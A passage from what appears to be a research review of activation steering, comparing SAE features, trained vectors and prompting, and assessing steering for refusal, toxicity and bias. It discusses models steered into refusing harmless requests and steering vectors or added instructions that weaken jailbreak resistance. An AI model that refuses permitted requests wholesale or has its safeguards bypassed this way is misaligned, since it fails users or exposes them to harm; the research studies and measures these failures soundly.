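Easier concepts are only part of the explanation, however. The gap between SAE steering and prompting on the concept rating nearly closed with the new labels but stayed wide with Neuronpedia's. The same judge rated both methods on the same concepts, so the features did follow their new labels unusually well. In another comparison, Jørgensen and Hansen gave their selected features the old Neuronpedia labels and still got better steering than from random features. The rebuttal is good evidence that some SAE features reliably steer a model towards a known topic, but much weaker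 evidence that a developer could find one for a topic chosen in advance.

These features still differ from prompting mainly in the quality of the rest of the answer. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

They also suspect that the judge misses some successes. One answer, steered towards "training" in the sports forum, filled a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", the term for muscle growth, and scored 0 for concept. It also scored 0 for fluency, so a higher concept rating would not have changed the overall score. In a small trial, Danish students sometimes gave higher ratings than the judge, but there was no clear evidence that the judge favours any method.

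### Did AxBench use one strength for every feature?

The AxBench paper describes choosing the steering strength for each concept, using half of its instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen write instead that AxBench used a single strength for all features, and they present their separate choice for each feature as an improvement. Using a single strength would be a serious flaw, because features differ in how strongly they can be steered before the text breaks down. But Arad and colleagues also chose the strength for each concept when they re-ran the benchmark, and Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, describe selection for each vector as the usual practice and object to the effort it takes.

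The rebuttal appears to be wrong on this point, though its procedure is more careful. It chooses the steering strength on 15 instructions instead of 5, so a lucky answer has less influence. This probably had little effect on the scores, because when Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels, the result largely agreed with AxBench. If the choice of strength had been lowering SAE scores, those features should have improved too.

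Sparsity doesn't explain the difference either. The rebuttal's main results come from sparser SAEs than AxBench used, but less sparse ones did about as well.

### Selecting features by their effect

Arad and colleagues proposed the output filter that the rebuttal uses. They project a feature's direction onto the model's vocabulary to find the 20 tokens it should promote. Then they amplify the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and look at the highest-ranked of those tokens:

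output score = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

minus the same quantity without steering. A feature scores near 1 if amplifying it makes one of its own tokens almost certain, and near 0 if it has no such effect. Features with high output scores were mostly in the last third of the layers. Those that best matched their input were mostly in the early layers, and few features did both.

With the filter, SAE steering scored 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31 on AxBench's concepts for Gemma 2 9B. Arad and colleagues report this as a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's 0.191 and 0.140. But their own run without the filter scored 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter itself multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

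They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge raised the unfiltered scores. They had also switched to another judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and changed the order of averaging. AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages over answers. Arad and colleagues first average each rating over the answers and then take the harmonic mean. Suppose steering produces two answers for a concept:

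| | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average rating | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

AxBench's scoring method gives this concept a 0 and the other gives it a 1, although neither answer did what was asked. The second scoring method can never give a lower score than the first, and it raises scores most when the method being tested alternates between ignoring the concept and ignoring the instruction. Arad and colleagues' comparison of 0.546 with the published scores for LoRA and prompting is therefore unreliable.

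The filter also removes concepts whose features fail, while the published scores for other methods cover all 500 concepts. The gain at layer 20 depends on the cut-off. The strictest cut-off gave 0.546, but the three looser ones gave between 0.325 and 0.373.

Independent tests found a smaller benefit or none. In the rebuttal, removing the output-score filter lowered performance only modestly. Liu and colleagues tested the filter on 500 concepts with Gemma 2 2B, where unfiltered steering scored 0.140. Steering with their own filter scored 23.2% higher than with no filter and 30.5% higher than with the output-score filter, which implies that the output-score filter did about 6% worse than none. This result doesn't refute the gain on the larger 9B model, but it is a reason not to expect a doubling elsewhere.

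More evidence supports the general point that a feature's activity is a poor guide to its effect. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that, across several tasks and steering methods, selecting the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour was not the best choice.

### Vectors trained to steer

Other replies to AxBench kept the simple operation of adding a vector and changed how they obtained it. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained vectors on pairs of responses to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. Their method, RePS, adds the vector and increases

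Δ = (β / |s|) log p(s) − (1 / |o|) log p(o)

where s is the response with the concept, o is the ordinary response, and |s| and |o| are their lengths in tokens. The weight β is at least 1 and grows when the unsteered model finds s much less likely than o. The training also covers the reverse case. It removes the vector's direction from the activations and rewards the ordinary response.

Bao and colleagues trained the strength together with the direction, which removes the search for a strength afterwards. They also found that steering as few as four tokens of the prompt was enough, with no changes while the model writes. These are AxBench scores on one layer of each model:

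| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
| Prompt-only vector | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

A trained vector did nearly three times as well as the difference of means on both Gemma models, so AxBench's low scores for SAEs and the difference of means don't reflect a limit on what one added vector can do. But someone has to supply training examples for every concept, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

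The trained vectors beat prompting on two of the three models, but the lead on Qwen is small and was measured on 100 concepts. If the two methods' scores for a concept typically differed by about 0.4, the standard error would be 0.04, as large as the lead. The lead on Gemma 2 2B is more convincing, although Bao and colleagues took the prompting score from AxBench instead of remeasuring it.

The advantage also disappeared on school mathematics problems with prompts of about 1,000 tokens. The model had to include the concept in its solution, and prompting got the best steering score on all three models. On Qwen, prompting scored 1.47 and the prompt-only vector scored 1.08. Accuracy was 97.0% without steering, 93.4% with prompting, 79.2% with the prompt-only vector and 6.9% with a vector applied to every token. Raj had found much smaller losses in mathematics with CAA, but that test used limited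 steering strength to protect other abilities, whereas AxBench rewards vectors strong enough to change the subject.

### Is prompting a fair baseline?

Jørgensen and Hansen remark that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions. SAE steering doesn't use that training. This doesn't matter to a developer who wants to know which method works, since the training is already done. Prompting also needs no access to the model's weights, no examples and no search for a strength. If anything, AxBench favours the other methods, because it tries each at several strengths but tests prompting with only one automatically written prompt.

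The objection is stronger when researchers use SAEs to learn about a model. If steering with a feature reliably changes the topic of an answer, that is evidence that the feature's label is correct, whether or not a prompt can do the same. The right comparison is with a random or differently labelled feature. Older models such as LLaMA-7B, which gained little from instructions, are another exception.

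Prompting is also a weak defence when someone else can add to the prompt. Bao and colleagues inserted requests to avoid the target concept into the instructions, and prompting was the easiest method to override. Similarly, when Wu, Yu and colleagues tried to suppress a concept, attacks that bypassed a written instruction failed against their trained interventions. AxBench's standard instructions contain no such conflict, so its ranking may not hold for a system facing hostile users. But these results come from trained interventions, so they don't show that SAE features have the same advantage.

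### From topics to truthfulness and safety

A topic is in one way easy to steer towards, because making a few words more likely goes a long way towards including it. The output score of Arad and colleagues selects features for this ability. For example, a vector that makes "baseball" more likely helps on every question about baseball. Truthfulness has no vocabulary of its own, so a vector that makes "no" more likely helps only on questions where "no" is the right answer. A feature that does well on AxBench may therefore do nothing for truthfulness.

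AxBench is harder than a safety test in another way. Its topics have nothing to do with the user's request, so raising the concept rating tends to lower the instruction rating, whereas making an answer more truthful usually serves the request better. AxBench may also overstate prompting's advantage for broad tendencies. Bas and Novak found that steering matched prompting on personality traits but not on public figures, which are closer to AxBench's specific subjects.

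AxBench doesn't test factual accuracy, so the best evidence that prompting is hard to beat on truthfulness is its 12-point gain on TruthfulQA under Sun's original judge. On social bias, Anthropic's *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering* gives an example of what a topic score would miss. Amplifying a feature labelled "Neutrality and impartiality" reduced the model's overall bias on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social stereotypes, but the model also answered fewer of them correctly.

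## Steering for refusal and other safety behaviours

Simple steering towards refusal often makes a model reject harmless requests along with harmful ones. Newer methods are designed to intervene only when a request is harmful, and others are designed to reduce toxic or biased text. Their developers report large gains, but there are few independent re-tests. The broadest is *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), which compared five older methods on three models. The methods reduced bias only slightly and often changed behaviours the researchers had not targeted.

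### Counting unwanted refusals

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, built a refusal vector by combining each of 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal, such as "Sorry I can't", and 100 openings of a helpful answer. With this vector added, Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B refused to write a story that romanticised suicide, but it also refused to name two countries that use the euro. CAA's refusal vector, by contrast, did not make models refuse more in their written answers, perhaps because it came from answer letters instead of the opening words of a refusal.

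A refusal rate measured only on harmful requests cannot reveal unwanted refusals. Suppose researchers test a model on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests:

| | Unsteered | Steered on every request | Steered selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 80 | 96 | 92 |
| Harmless requests refused | 2 | 40 | 3 |
| Difference | 78 | 56 | 89 |

The model steered on every request looks safest when judged only on harmful requests. If 1% of real requests are harmful, then out of 10,000 requests this model would refuse 16 more harmful ones than the unsteered model and 3,762 more harmless ones, or about 235 unwanted refusals for each additional harmful request refused. Selective steering would refuse 12 more harmful requests and 99 more harmless ones, or about 8 unwanted refusals for each. A developer who fears a single disastrous answer might accept the larger number of unwanted refusals,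 but needs the refusal rates on both harmful and harmless requests to decide.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) applied CAA vectors for various traits to six models and tested the steered models on JailbreakBench, which contains both harmful and harmless requests. A vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights generally made models more resistant to jailbreaks, but it also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests. If the test had included only harmful requests, this vector would have looked like a safety improvement.

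### Steering only on harmful requests

To avoid unwanted refusals, Lee and colleagues added a gate:

h′ = h + gαv

Here v is the refusal vector and g is either 1 or 0. The gate compares the activation h with a condition vector that represents harmful requests, and sets g to 1 if their similarity passes a threshold. The condition vector comes from contrasting 4,050 machine-written harmful requests from 45 categories with ordinary instructions. An automatic search then chose the layer and the threshold. With the gate, the Qwen model still refused the suicide story and now answered the question about the euro, although it wrongly named the European Union as the first country.

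The gate is a classifier, and its errors largely determine how well the method works. Let t be the share of harmful requests it detects and f the share of harmless requests it flags by mistake. If the model refuses every request that the gate flags, then

harmful requests refused = t + (1 − t) × a

harmless requests refused = f + (1 − f) × b

where a and b are the unsteered refusal rates. With t = 0.90, f = 0.02, a = 0.50 and b = 0.01, the model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. A separate classifier that returned a fixed refusal would achieve the same rates, so it is the natural baseline for this method. The gate's main advantage is that it reuses activations the model has already computed.

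The choice of harmless examples also matters. Ordinary instructions are easy to tell apart from harmful requests, but a question like "How do I kill a Python process?" is a harder test because it sounds dangerous.

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, object that such gates depend on hand-made rules with little theory behind them. Their method replaces the fixed vector with a matrix Δ, learned from examples:

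h′ = h + λΔh

Δ is chosen so that, for an activation h, Δh is close to zero when the request is harmless and close to the refusal vector r when it is harmful. The number λ sets the steering strength. As a toy model, suppose every harmless training request has an activation of the form (x, 0), and Δ maps any activation (x, y) to y × r. Steering then leaves the harmless activation (3, 0) unchanged and adds the whole refusal vector to the harmful activation (3, 1). But it adds half of that vector to a new harmless request at (3, 0.5). The mathematical guarantee covers only directions that appear in the harmless training examples, so a new kind of harmless request could still trigger refusals.

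Sheng and colleagues report that models steered with AlphaSteer resisted a wide range of jailbreaks better than models steered with earlier methods, and largely kept their general abilities. Jailbreaks are a more demanding test than plain harmful requests, which current models already refuse most of the time.

### Rotating activations towards refusal

*Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) rotates activations instead of adding a vector to them. Vu and Nguyen choose a plane that contains the refusal direction, turn the part of the activation in that plane to a set angle, and leave the rest unchanged. For example, if the plane is defined by the first two coordinates, a rotation can turn (3, 4, 12) into (5, 0, 12). The length stays 13, whereas adding a vector usually changes it.

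They tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families on 104 harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset. At angles near the refusal direction, all six refused often and gave few harmful answers, though the effect was weakest on Gemma 2 9B. The experiment shows that rotation can control refusal, but it had almost no room to show a gain in safety because the unsteered models' harmfulness scores were already close to zero. Siu and colleagues did not test steering towards refusal, partly because their unsteered models also left little room for improvement, complying with fewer than 5% of harmful requests, and partly because adding a refusal vector makes models refuse indiscriminately.

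The main safety test in *Angular Steering* contained no harmless requests, so it does not measure unwanted refusals, but the paper offers some indirect evidence that they are not widespread. The preferred version rotates an activation only if it already points towards refusal, which should leave most harmless requests unaffected. Models steered this way mostly kept their scores on six small benchmarks, except Qwen2.5 3B at some angles. The school mathematics benchmark requires written solutions, so a model that refused everything could not have kept its score.

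As a control, Vu and Nguyen rotated activations in a random plane. This had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models, which is evidence that the learned direction matters. But the control was probably much gentler than the real intervention. If activations have 4,096 numbers and the plane is uniformly random, the plane contains on average

2 / 4,096 of the squared length, or about √(2 / 4,096) = 2.2% of the length

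Even a half-turn would move a typical activation by only about 4.4% of its length. A fairer control would use planes unrelated to refusal that contain as much of each activation as the learned plane does.

### Three judges, one set of answers

The measured safety of a model can depend more on the judge than on the steering. Guérand and Nguyen (2026), in *Topological Steering*, scored the answers of unsteered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to 104 AdvBench requests in three ways:

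| Judge | What it counts | Answers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | Unsafe answers | 53 (51.0%) |
| HarmBench's own classifier | Harmful answers | 1 (1.0%) |
| Phrase matching | Answers without a stock refusal phrase | 3 (2.9%) |

Only three answers lacked a refusal phrase, so at least 50 of the 53 that Llama Guard marked unsafe contained one. HarmBench's classifier marked only one answer harmful, so a fault in the set-up is more likely than answers that apologised and then complied. Llama Guard may, for example, have reacted to the harmful request instead of the answer. In *Angular Steering*, which shares an author and also used 104 AdvBench requests, Llama Guard 3 gave unsteered models scores near zero. Guérand and Nguyen warn that a judge's scores can change with its prompt template or server settings, even when the answers stay the same.

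Phrase matching counts a refusal in unusual words as compliance, and it counts an answer that opens with an apology but then gives harmful advice as a refusal. It is especially risky for a vector like the one Lee and colleagues built from typical refusal openings, because the vector may promote the same phrases that phrase matching counts as refusals.

Steering can also damage a model so that it produces garbled text. Phrase matching counts this text as compliance because it contains no refusal, while a safety classifier may label it safe because it contains nothing harmful. The same model can therefore look dangerous under one method and safe under the other. Li, Fastowski and colleagues handled this better by giving their judge model, GPT-4o-mini, a separate category for incomprehensible answers.

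### LinEAS and toxic text

The clearest gains are in toxicity. Rodríguez and colleagues trained LinEAS on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, then had four models continue 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and 2,546 from Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET). The models produced much more toxic text on TET. A toxicity classifier based on the RoBERTa language model was used to evaluate the continuations. Each cell below gives the percentage of toxic continuations on RealToxicityPrompts, followed by the percentage on TET.

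| Model | Unsteered | Prompt | ITI | LinEAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 3.0 / 23.1 | 4.1 / 21.0 | 1.9 / 18.2 | 1.1 / 12.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.0 / 13.4 | 4.6 / 12.3 | 1.2 / 7.2 | 0.7 / 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 4.3 / 18.6 | 4.2 / 15.7 | 2.8 / 15.2 | 2.3 / 12.1 |
| Qwen-7B | 3.9 / 25.2 | 6.8 / 21.2 | 3.0 / 20.7 | 1.9 / 15.4 |

The headline result for LinEAS is also its best case, a 5.5-fold reduction in toxic continuations on Gemma 2 2B, from about 40 in 1,000 to 7. On TET, LinEAS cut toxicity by 70% on Gemma and by 35–45% on the other three models. These reductions are still substantial, and MMLU scores fell by less than a point.

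The prompt was a single sentence asking for a non-toxic continuation. It increased toxicity in three of the four models on RealToxicityPrompts and reduced it slightly on TET. This is weak evidence about prompting in modern chatbots, because the four models appear to be base models, which follow instructions poorly.

Rodríguez and colleagues also trained a stronger baseline, a LoRA adapter with the toxicity classifier as its reward. On TET, the adapter did only slightly better than LinEAS on Gemma (3.5% toxicity against 4.0%), but on the other three models its toxicity was 37–58% lower than that of LinEAS. The adapter had an unfair advantage because it was trained on the same classifier that scored the results, and it took about ten times as long to train as LinEAS.

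A toxicity score needs a separate check on text quality, because random text is rarely toxic. When Rodríguez and colleagues applied CAA to every layer of DeepSeek-7B, only 0.07% of continuations to RealToxicityPrompts were toxic, but perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 8.5 to more than 1,000, and MMLU accuracy fell to 23%, about what guessing would give. They used CAA's default strength, so these results don't show what a tuned version could do. Applying CAA at the same strength to the middle layer alone barely changed toxicity.

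Neither *SteeringSafety* nor the audit by Li, Fastowski and colleagues covers LinEAS or Angular Steering, so the evidence for both methods still comes mainly from their developers.

### Bias and side effects

Siu and colleagues tested five ways of building and applying a steering direction, including CAA and two methods based on *Representation Engineering*. They used Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and 18 datasets covering nine areas of behaviour. For bias, they used BBQ's questions about stereotypes and a second test of whether the model agrees with toxic statements about groups of people. They scored both by matching the answers to the correct options, without a judge model.

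They measured the gain as a share of the remaining errors:

effectiveness = (steered accuracy − unsteered accuracy) / (1 − unsteered accuracy)

A rise from 80% to 84% is therefore an effectiveness of 20%. No method reached that figure on bias. Siu and colleagues suggest that current methods struggle with subtle changes in behaviour, which may be the better of their two explanations. The other is that the models were already accurate, leaving little to improve, but the formula adjusts for this by dividing the gain by the original error rate.

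The effect of steering on hallucination depended heavily on the model. On questions about facts from Wikipedia, CAA and one other method improved Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by roughly half, but no method helped much on Gemma or Qwen.

They measured side effects as the root-mean-square change across all datasets outside the target area. Side effects were largest on social behaviours, such as sycophancy and favouring particular brands, and on moral and political judgements, where they exceeded 10 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B and reached about 5 on the other two models. On reasoning tests, they stayed below 2 points.

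This measure counts improvements as well as harm, and random variation also raises it. On a 100-question test, 20 verdicts changing by chance would typically produce a 4.5-point effect. Some of the 5-point effects could therefore be noise, but the largest shifts are much harder to explain by chance. Steering against hallucination moved political answers by as much as 28 points to the left on one model and 25 points to the right on another, which a developer who checked only factual accuracy would have missed.

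Siu and colleagues also independently tested the gate from Lee and colleagues. For hallucination, gated steering was usually the most effective setting and had only minor side effects. It did worse for bias because the test questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to calibrate the gate, so the gate triggered too often. The gate's usefulness therefore depends on how easily it can tell which requests need steering.

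Steering for an unrelated purpose can also weaken a model's safeguards. Li, Fastowski and colleagues measured changes in jailbreak success from a 50-point fall to a 57-point rise, depending on the vector and the model. When they removed the part of each vector that overlapped with the model's refusal direction, the average change shrank by only 11–25%. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) likewise concludes that a reliable fix has to address more than one known direction. Until such a fix exists, developers need to repeat their safety tests after adding any steering vector, even one for writing style.

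### Broad tendencies and specific rules

Safety policies often require more than a general tendency to refuse. A developer may want a model to decline one kind of medical question, answer another and recommend a particular helpline for a third. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) did not test safety, but its results suggest that steering is poorly suited to such specific rules.

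They compared prompting and steering on personality, sentiment and language features at three levels of detail. A broad goal might be to express enthusiasm, a narrower one to express it through celebratory emphasis, and the most specific one to use the word "hooray". GPT-4.1-mini rated the concept, relevance and fluency of each answer from 0 to 4. The table gives the harmonic mean of the three ratings for Gemma 2 9B, averaged over the three areas.

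| Goal | Unsteered | Prompting | Difference of means | RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad trait | 1.19 | 2.96 | 3.00 | 3.02 |
| Manner of expression | 1.18 | 3.21 | 2.85 | 2.72 |
| Exact wording | 0.07 | 3.12 | 0.09 | 1.92 |

Steering matched prompting on broad traits but did much worse on exact wording. If the same is true of safety, a refusal vector could make a model more cautious in general but could not replace a written policy. Researchers could test this by giving the same model a policy, a refusal vector or both, and comparing how it responds to jailbreaks and to harmless requests that sound dangerous.
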